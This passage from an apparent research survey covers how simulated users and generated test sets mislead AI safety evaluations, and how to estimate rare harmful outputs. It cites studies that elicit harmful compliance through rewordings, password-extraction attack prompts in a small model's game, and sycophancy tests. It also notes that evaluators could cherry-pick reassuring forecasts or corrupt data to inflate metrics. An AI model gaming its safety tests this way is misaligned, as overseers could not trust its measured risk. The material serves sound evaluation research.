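| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also gave the agent more information at once. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write like users, averaged 4.8 details, such as names and order numbers, per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while simulators tended to politely try another approach.

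Zhou and colleagues score each feature from 0 to 100 with the Dice coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Here $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the value for real people. GPT-4o scores 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7 out of 100, for short turns and 48 for polite ones. The coefficient compares only averages. A simulator whose customers were all polite in 15.3% of their turns would score 100 for politeness, even if some real customers are always polite and most never are.

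The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and with the easiest it completed 77.8%, failing about 40% less often than with humans. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the agent rarely has to ask for missing details or deal with an impatient customer.

The same bias could hide unsafe behaviour. Suppose a model fails on 100 of every 100,000 short, unclear messages and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate would be 29 per 100,000 with the people's share of short turns, but 1 per 100,000 with GPT-4o's share. A test with polite simulated customers would also miss a model that breaks the rules only when someone shouts at it. The bias could also make an agent look less safe than it is, because a simulated customer who goes along with the agent's mistakes may let it finish a harmful action that a real person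 would have stopped.

The people in this study role-played from written instructions. Real customers have their own money at stake and are probably angrier, so the true gap may be larger. The study's word lists can detect emotions, but they cannot show that a particular mistake by the agent caused an outburst.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to those measured in humans, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. Whatever the prompt, a classifier could still rank a real session above a simulated one at least 85% of the time. *AutoSim* reports closing the gap by changing the simulator's weights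 instead.

Simulated users can also be too careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often followed security advice more strictly than people do. Real people tend to disclose more about themselves when they are given explicit control over their data, but some simulators disclosed less. A privacy test built on such users would include too little of the oversharing that an assistant has to handle safely.

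### Reactions to the model's answers

In a multi-turn conversation, the test inputs depend partly on the tested model because the user reacts to its answers. A simulator can object as often as real users do, but to different things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed one of the user's views. It compares the user's real next message with one that GPT-6 Luna wrote in the user's place. Another model judged whether each message pushed back and whether the assistant had been right.

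| Assistant's reply | Real users push back | GPT-6 Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly endorses the user's view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrongly endorses it | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| Correctly challenges it | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly challenges it | 23.8% | 48.8% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was wrong, even when that meant attacking the opinion Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna's reply explained why it fails.

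Huang concludes that such a simulator tests a model's fact-checking more than its ability to hold a position when someone disagrees. The table suggests a narrower problem. When the model's challenge was correct, so that giving in would be sycophantic, Luna pushed back about as often as people did. But Luna also made many more justified objections, to which a model should give in. A test that counted every concession as sycophancy would therefore overstate the sycophancy rate, while one that checked who was right would be much less affected.

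The split by correctness was unplanned, and two judging models agreed on it only moderately. The finding also does not hold for every simulator. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges roughly as people did, but they pushed back far more often than people overall, up to 50% of the time after a challenge compared with about 21% for people. Showing Luna real users' replies in similar situations brought its overall level of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

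### The mix of behaviours

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. Each simulator received a summary of what a real user had wanted and held a new conversation with a fixed assistant. A language model then described how the real or simulated user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Mehri and colleagues converted the descriptions to embeddings and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

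If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster $c$, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is zero when the two mixes are identical. As a baseline, the researchers compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
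|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b combined | 0.257 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators were many times further from real users than real users were from each other. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The clusters seem to capture something meaningful, because people shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

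On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced terse users who gave orders and treated the exchange as a transaction. It generated enthusiastic users who thanked the assistant a lot and said hello and goodbye. But it also reproduced users who reject a proposed solution or point out an error, so simulated users aren't too agreeable in every respect.

Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 as the simulator for each conversation removed only about 9% of Gemini's excess over the baseline on coding. Combining two similar simulators in this way did not help at all, and many of the 24 simulators were similar to one another. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that models may agree because they share an error, so a result that holds across several simulators may still be wrong for people.

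These figures also give a rough lower limit for the total variation distance, which is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Allowing for the baseline, the distance between Gemini's simulated users and real ones is at least about 0.2 on coding and 0.4 on writing. At a distance of 0.2, a failure rate could be off by as much as 20,000 per 100,000, so the fit gives no useful guarantee about that rate.

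Researchers can reduce the gap by fitting the mix of behaviours to real data. The generators trained on WildChat messages imitated users' wording, but the auditor still decided which situations occurred. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) instead takes the mix of behaviours from real conversations and leaves the wording to an ordinary simulator. A language model compares small groups of conversations, lists how the users differ, and labels each conversation accordingly. The method then estimates how often these attributes occur together, draws a combination at random, and instructs the simulator to follow it.

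The researchers first tested their method on artificial weather reports, where they knew the true mix. A model prompted without the method produced only 21% of the kinds of weather in the following year's records, and the method raised this to 68%. On coding conversations scored with Mehri and colleagues' measure, the method reduced GPT-5.5's divergence from 0.517 to 0.309 and Kimi K2.6's from 0.609 to 0.298. Personas from a public collection, which they had filtered for coding but not fitted to real users, brought almost no improvement and usually made the match worse.

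GPT-5.5's simulated users appeared in only 78% of the clusters that contained real users. Triaridis and colleagues took their attributes from just 600 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 0.02% of traffic has about an 11% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size, and the method cannot draw an attribute that is missing from the sample.

### Fidelity, diversity and validity

A test record for a tool-using agent may contain instructions and the expected tool calls and output, any of which can be wrong. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of a generated dataset. Validity is the share of records whose tool calls or outputs fulfil the instructions. Fidelity is how similar the generated records are to the real ones. Diversity is how much the generated records differ from each other.

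Two measures of fidelity are precision, the share of generated records that lie close to a real record, and recall, the share of real records that lie close to a generated one. Others compare real and generated data by how often each tool occurs or how hard the tasks are for several agents. The Vendi score measures diversity and works like a count of distinct records. A hundred identical records score 1, and a hundred completely dissimilar ones score 100.

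Wang and colleagues deliberately damaged real datasets to find out which faults these measures detect. The table summarises their results on 225 conversations about tourist attractions.

| Damage | Measures that reveal it | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask words and let a model fill the gaps | Precision falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 | Recall mostly stays above 0.7, and diversity rises |
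| Fill much of the set with one repeated conversation | Recall of outputs and diversity fall | Precision stays close to 1 |
| Replace correct tool inputs or outputs with wrong ones | Validity falls in proportion | Measures of the instructions, which stay the same |

A designer who reported only diversity could therefore improve the score by corrupting the data. In a case study, researchers took a dataset with too few of certain kinds of attraction and swapped in the missing keywords. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.00 to 0.82, because a request for sports attractions might still be followed by a question about museums.

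The masked data also still ranked the three test agents in nearly the right order, even though the pattern of tool calls had changed a lot. The strongest agent led on both good and poor data, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that a generated test would give the right failure rate.

Precision and recall are also weak for estimating rates because they measure only whether a similar record exists, not how many there are. If charged chats made up 1% of real traffic but 0.1% of the generated set, they could still count as covered under recall.

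Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, take the shares into account. They summarise each dataset as a set of topics with weights and split the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the summaries into two scores:

$$e^{-W/\kappa}=\text{fidelity}\times\text{diversity}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the typical distance between two topics drawn at random from the real data. Fidelity falls if generated topics are far from every real topic, and diversity falls if the topics are right but their shares are wrong. In their experiments, the two scores distinguished these faults, which a single score cannot do. But neither would reveal the loss of a very small slice of the data, because that loss barely changes the Wasserstein distance.

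### Why private generators lose rare records

Privacy is one of the main reasons to prefer a generator to replay, but a fitted generator is not automatically private, because it may repeat the records it learned from. The standard formal protection is differential privacy. In the definition that Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) use in *SYNBENCH*, a randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

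$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection.

Suppose only one conversation in the source data involves an unusual situation, and without that conversation the generated test set would have a 1% chance of including the situation. With $\varepsilon=1$ and negligible $\delta$, adding the conversation can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. If the generator reproduced the situation reliably, anyone reading its output could tell that the conversation was in the data.

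This limit weakens quickly as records accumulate. With five such conversations, the permitted factor is $e^5$, or about 148, which is too large to restrict a 1% chance. The definition itself therefore requires a generator to blur only situations that almost nobody was in, but practical methods lose much more detail. The most common method limits how much each record can change the model in a training step (clipping), then adds random noise to the combined change.

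Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, measured the loss using facts that no model could already have learned. They created about 200,000 records about fictional creatures and collected a similar number of recent news articles. Each fact in the main test on the creatures appeared in around 200 records. They fitted a generator to each collection, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the generated text, and asked it questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 4 billion parameters.

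| Questions | No training | Real text | Generated, no privacy | Generated, $\varepsilon=100$ | Generated, $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures, about 200 records per fact | 1.1 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| News, at least 200 records per fact | 14.1 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 20.6 | 5.8 |
| Creatures, one record per fact | 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each fact in the first row appeared in 0.1% of the records, five times the share of the missing slice in the earlier example. The ordinary generator preserved nearly all of these facts, and the private one lost nearly all of them. The formal privacy guarantee does not require this loss, since it permits almost any change with $\varepsilon=10$ and 200 records. Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping causes the loss, because it most reduces unusually large changes to the model, such as those caused by names and other rare words. Training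 the question-answering model privately on the real text did little better, so the problem lies mainly in private training, not in generating new text.

The private text kept the style and structure of the original but lost its facts. MAUVE, a common measure of similarity between two collections of text (1 is a perfect match), still fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 for the creature data when the researchers added privacy at $\varepsilon=10$.

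A test set does not need to teach facts, and a generator that has read about custody disputes on the web can write about one without learning about it from private data. The result matters more for things that appeared after the generator's original training, such as a product feature or a new way of misusing it, and new failures may well involve these.

*SYNBENCH* reports a similar result. Sun and colleagues tested four private methods of generating text on nine medical, financial and legal datasets, training classifiers on the generated text and testing them on real text. On a set of cancer research texts, one classifier scored 71.7 when trained on real data and 48.2 when trained on text from a non-private generator. With privacy at $\varepsilon=4$, the classifier scored 11.6 when trained on the same generator's text and 22.9 with the best of the other methods. Always guessing the most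 common answer would have scored 9.1.

They report that quality fell further the more the private data differed from the generator's original training text. Across the datasets, estimated overlap with that text had a correlation of 0.76 with the best MAUVE score, but there were only a handful of datasets, and they differed in many other ways. In a controlled test with OLMo-2, whose training text is public, greater overlap improved the classifiers by at most 3.4%. The overlap effect may therefore be modest, but it means results on public datasets can overstate how well a method will work on conversations no model has seen.

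*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results. The method converts the private texts to embeddings, groups them into clusters and adds noise to each cluster's average. A diffusion language model then writes new texts whose embeddings lie close to the noisy averages. With $\varepsilon=1$, a small model trained on generated medical abstracts predicted the next word fragment correctly 32.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 34.6% when trained on the real abstracts and 25.5% when trained on text from a conventionally trained private generator.

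The generator's training data may have included those abstracts, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. On conference reviews published after the models' release, a classifier trained on the generated text scored only 25% to 29% at predicting a review's rating, and the conventional method did just as well with one of the two generators. An average also describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, so an unusual text has little effect on it.

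A more basic problem for estimating a failure rate is that the method writes the same number of texts for every noisy average and does not release cluster sizes. If one cluster held the 99% of ordinary chats in the first section's example and another held the 1% of charged ones, half the generated set would be charged, and the measured rate would be 103 per 100,000 instead of 7. A developer could correct this by also releasing noisy cluster sizes, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. Adding one conversation changes a count by only one, so large clusters would need little noise, but the count for a very small cluster could be mostly noise.

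Some designers deliberately exclude rare texts. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) generate text only from regions where many users' texts lie close together. They also guarantee that the output will, with high probability, stay away from any text with fewer than a chosen number of neighbours. This protects people with unusual problems better than differential privacy alone, but a safety test built this way would leave out their situations. The designer decides which situations are left out by choosing the minimum number of neighbours.

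### From similarity to failure rates

None of these studies compared the rate of unsafe behaviour on generated inputs with the rate in real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for replay. The nearest evidence is the customer-service agent's success rates with people and with simulators. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the two rates.

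That gap did not correspond to the similarity scores. GPT-4o, whose messages were long and polite, scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but its average gap was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Qwen3-235B wrote much more like a person, scoring 60.8 for style, but had a larger gap of 11.7 points. A designer who chose the more human-sounding simulator would not have got a more accurate success rate.

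Even the difference of 8.1 percentage points between groups of people equals 8,100 per 100,000. A comparison this coarse can show that a simulator makes an ordinary task too easy, but it could not detect an error in a failure rate of 10 per 100,000.

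## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A model that answers a billion messages a day and fails once in 10 million will fail about 100 times a day. A developer who replays a million conversations before release will probably see none of these failures. If the failure rate is $r$ and the $n$ test conversations are independent draws from the traffic, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a test without failures leaves plausible:

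$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appeared in the roughly 200,000 prefixes behind Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is 1.5 per 100,000.

| Conversations tested | Upper bound if none fails, per 100,000 | Chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 1% |
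| 1 million | 0.3 | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.03 | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.01 | 95% |

A generator can write 30 million conversations if the developer pays for the computation, but the bound then applies to the rate on generated inputs, $r_G$. For the real rate, the evaluator has to add the total variation distance:

$$r\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}+\mathrm{TV}(D,G)$$

With 30 million generated conversations, no failures and a distance of 0.01, the first term is 0.01 per 100,000 and the second is 1,000 per 100,000. Generating more conversations reduces only the first term.

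### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by the groups' shares of the traffic. If group $h$ has share $w_h$ and failure rate $r_h$, and the model fails $k_h$ times on $n_h$ inputs from it, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat r=\sum_h w_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}$$

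Suppose all failures occur in a slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations there. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. An evaluator would need to draw 10 million conversations uniformly from all traffic to expect ten failures, but only 10,000 from the slice. Ten failures in those 10,000 give an overall estimate of 0.001 × 10 / 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about a third of that.

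This thousandfold saving depends on knowing the slice's weight. If the slice makes up 0.2% of traffic and the evaluator believes it is 0.1%, the estimate will be half the true rate. Testing more conversations from the slice would reduce sampling error but would not correct this bias.

It also depends on the model not failing elsewhere. If the model also fails once in a million conversations on the other 99.9% of traffic, the true rate doubles but the estimate stays the same. To rule out a rate that high, the evaluator would need about 3 million conversations from outside the slice without a failure. The whole test would then take 3.01 million conversations instead of 10 million, which reduces the saving to about threefold.

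Oversampling a risky group can make the estimate worse. In the first section's example, the model fails 40 times as often on charged chats as on ordinary ones, but charged chats make up only 1% of traffic and cause only 2 of the 7 failures per 100,000 chats. With 100,000 chats drawn uniformly, the standard error is 2.6 per 100,000. If half of the chats are charged and the evaluator weights the results correctly, it rises to 3.1, because the test has too few of the ordinary chats that cause most failures. The standard error is lowest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to $w_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$, where $w_h$ is the group's share of traffic and $r_h$ is its failure rate. In this example, the best sample is 6% charged chats and has a standard error of 2.4, only slightly better than uniform sampling. Oversampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed only when a small,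 known part of the traffic causes nearly all the failures.

### What a generator can add to a slice

A developer may not have 10,000 real conversations from a rare slice. A sample of 100,000 would contain only about 100 from a slice that makes up 0.1% of conversations. Replaying each of those 100 times would yield 10,000 responses, but to only 100 different situations. A generator could write thousands of new conversations using the 100 as examples. Expanding rare slices in this way is one of the more promising uses of a generator.

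The weight has to come from a count in real traffic, because the generator will write 10,000 conversations about custody disputes if asked, however often real users bring them up. The count takes little work, since nobody has to run the new model or grade its responses. If 100 of 100,000 conversations fall in the slice, the estimated share has a relative standard error of about 10%, much less than the uncertainty from observing only ten failures.

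With millions of conversations, a classifier has to estimate what share of traffic belongs to the slice, and its mistakes matter more with generated inputs than with replay. Suppose it correctly finds the slice's 0.1% of traffic but also wrongly includes another 0.1%, doubling the estimated share. If the evaluator replays the conversations that the classifier picked, half of them are ordinary, so their failure rate is half as high and the two errors cancel. If a generator instead writes 10,000 conversations that all belong to the slice, the estimate is twice the true rate. People would have to check a sample of the classifier's decisions to correct the estimated share.

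The generator also determines the mix of conversations within the slice. If all the slice's failures come from a kind of conversation that makes up 5% of its real conversations but only 2% of its generated ones, the estimated failure rate will be 40% of the true rate, even if the slice is weighted correctly. An evaluator could divide the slice further, but would then have fewer real conversations to check each part against.

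### Weighting every input separately

Importance sampling gives each input its own weight instead of one weight per group. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution $G$ that favours likely failures and corrects for the difference from real traffic $D$:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,q(x)\right],\qquad \hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(x_i)}{G(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model fails on input $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. A failure on an input that $G$ produces 500 times as often as real users do counts as 1/500 of a failure. $G$ must be able to produce every input on which the model can fail. If it produces some of them too rarely, the estimate is still right on average across repeated tests, but individual estimates can be badly wrong. Most tests will miss those inputs and give an estimate that is too low, while a few will include one with a very large weight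 and give an estimate that is far too high.

When the generator is a language model that writes one word at a time, an evaluator can compute $G(x)$ exactly for any text, but nobody knows $D(x)$, the probability that a user will send a particular conversation. Stratified sampling is easier to use on real traffic because it requires only the shares of traffic that fall into a few groups.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this obstacle by defining the input distribution themselves. They estimated how often a small language model would rank a given token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely to come next, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One group of methods, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produce the target token and weighted the results to correct for the search. Another group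 fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it. Importance sampling did best, and both groups beat plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton suggest that a generative model could serve as the input distribution in more realistic settings. That would make every input's probability computable, but the methods would then estimate $r_G$ instead of $r$.

Searching for inputs also stops working when the target is rare enough. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input at all, so the estimate is zero. They use a technique called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

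$$P(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The score $s$ measures how close the model is to producing the target, and the levels $L_k$ rise in steps to the threshold $\tau$. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method discards the cases below the new level, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of to text. They fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and any error in that distribution's tail carries over into the estimate.

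Which method did better depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest older method, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolations, on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer either score. Wu and Hilton's scoring could not handle estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

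### Rare outputs and rare inputs

Suppose one model has a one in 10 million chance of failing on every message, while another always fails on one message in 10 million and never on the rest. Both have the same unsafe-behaviour rate, and an evaluator who sampled messages uniformly and drew one response to each couldn't tell them apart. The mix of test messages doesn't matter for the first model, so a poor generator would do no harm, and the evaluator only has to measure a very small probability. The second model would never fail on ordinary messages, however carefully the evaluator measured, so the test would depend entirely on whether the generator produced the message that triggers the failure.

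Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have a good method for rare outputs. They take one fixed request and estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to it. They sample responses from an altered, less safe version of the model and weight each response by how much less likely the original model is to write it:

$$q(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim u(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{u(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]$$

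Here $p$ is the original model, $u$ is the unsafe version, and $h(y)$ is 1 if a judge labels the response $y$ harmful. In a simplified case, the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten, so each harmful response gets a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version would be harmful, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses. The evaluator can compute the weights here because both versions are language models that assign a probability to each response.

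Angell and colleagues showed that testing one response per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74.0%. The researchers' estimates of the probability of a harmful response to each request matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

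The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 samples per request. If the true probability of a harmful response is one in 10,000, that many samples will contain none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference value of zero from the comparison. They also report an estimate of five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which is too small to feasibly check by plain sampling.

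Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model. They blend it with the original in varying proportions, measure how often the model complies with harmful requests in blends where compliance is still common, and extrapolate the trend to the original. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) covers rare outputs more generally, including ways to study what they look like and how often they occur.

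The method still needs realistic inputs. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A generator that gets every topic and its share right could therefore still give a badly wrong failure rate if it misses some of the ways people phrase their requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside evaluators lack. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of requests and left modeling ordinary users' prompts to future work.

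### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records no failures may still include queries that could cause them. A query with a 1% chance of a harmful response will probably look safe if the evaluator samples only one response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability, the same quantity as $q(x)$. They measure it for every query in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

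They first convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log q)$, which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score above $\psi$:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, should exceed. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

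For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so that none of them looks dangerous. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

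To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

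Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. But most errors were cautious, since the method underestimated the true value only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

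A forecast for the single worst query is not a failure rate. Jones and colleagues come closer to one with what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-q(x_i)\big)$$

A 50% aggregate risk over 500,000 queries corresponds to a rate of about 0.14 per 100,000. Forecasts of this risk for up to 500,000 queries, made from a test set of 1,000, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. Replay's median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5, but replay was used to forecast behaviours common enough to count.

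Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the test set, because only ten queries determine the line. For the worst query among 10,000, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. They also used each of 1,000 random test sets to forecast how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. Averaging these forecasts cut the error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude, so about half of the error came from which queries happened to be in the set. A designer who draws several test sets and reports the most reassuring forecast could therefore make a model look considerably safer.

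Angell and colleagues' method could produce an estimate that counts every harmful answer instead of a single specific one. In a related forecast, they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The random split made this fairly easy, since most of the original requests would have had rewordings in both groups.

### Forecasts from inputs with a thin tail

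Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment queries from the same generator. Their results therefore show how well a small sample of a generator's output predicts a larger one, but not whether it predicts real traffic. If the generator rarely or never produces the unusual situations in which a model fails, as the experiments on generators' tails suggest it may, then the ten highest scores, and the line fitted to them, all come from common situations.

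Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out how likely this is. If a risky kind of input has share $\epsilon_G$ in the test distribution and $\epsilon_D$ in deployment, the chance that $m$ test inputs miss it and $N$ deployment inputs include it is

$$(1-\epsilon_G)^m\,\big[1-(1-\epsilon_D)^N\big]$$

A slice that makes up 0.02% of real traffic accounts for about 200 conversations in a deployment of a million. If 10,000 test inputs are generated with the slice at that same rate, the chance that none of them contains it is 14%. If the generator produces the slice a tenth as often, the chance rises to 82%, and if it never produces the slice, a test set of any size will miss it.

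The Wasserstein distance would not reveal the omission either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, this distance can be tiny even when the highest score in the test is far from the highest score in deployment.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the typical error of the forecast for the worst prompt rose from just under two orders of magnitude to almost four. A generator that writes mostly mild requests could cause similar errors, although these attacks were artificial and the model was tiny.

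Forecasts can also be inaccurate with real prompts if there are too few of them. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. These factors are a somewhat unfair measure of the method, because Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 queries and each factor comes from the deployment size at which the forecast for that model was least accurate.

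With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts for four of five WildChat scores were too high on average. For offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores have an upper limit, so the real values level off while the fitted line keeps rising. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, the forecasts are somewhat too high because of how the method assigns ranks to the top ten scores. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test set, the forecast corresponds on average to the worst query in a deployment 4.6 times that size. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct it by adding the same safety margin to every forecast.

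Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, and it worked almost as well when the test prompts were all mild. But the training needed samples of the harsher deployment prompts, which a developer relying on a thin-tailed generator would not have.

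## Choices that remain after a test set is tied to data

Every forecast from a test set depends on real records that somebody chose, and simulation researchers have mostly chosen theirs without a rule. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* reports, from two surveys of published work, that simulations with settings taken from real data almost always use one or two datasets. Researchers rarely explain why they chose those datasets, and often seem to have chosen them for convenience.

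A researcher who fits the distribution of earnings to real data instead of inventing it can still try several datasets and publish the one in which a favoured method wins. Using a single dataset is risky even for a researcher with no favoured method, because a simulation can closely resemble one real situation without being typical of the situations that readers care about. For example, a generator fitted to one week of chat traffic might reproduce that week accurately and still be a poor guide to exam season or to a coding agent.

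### Selecting source data by rule

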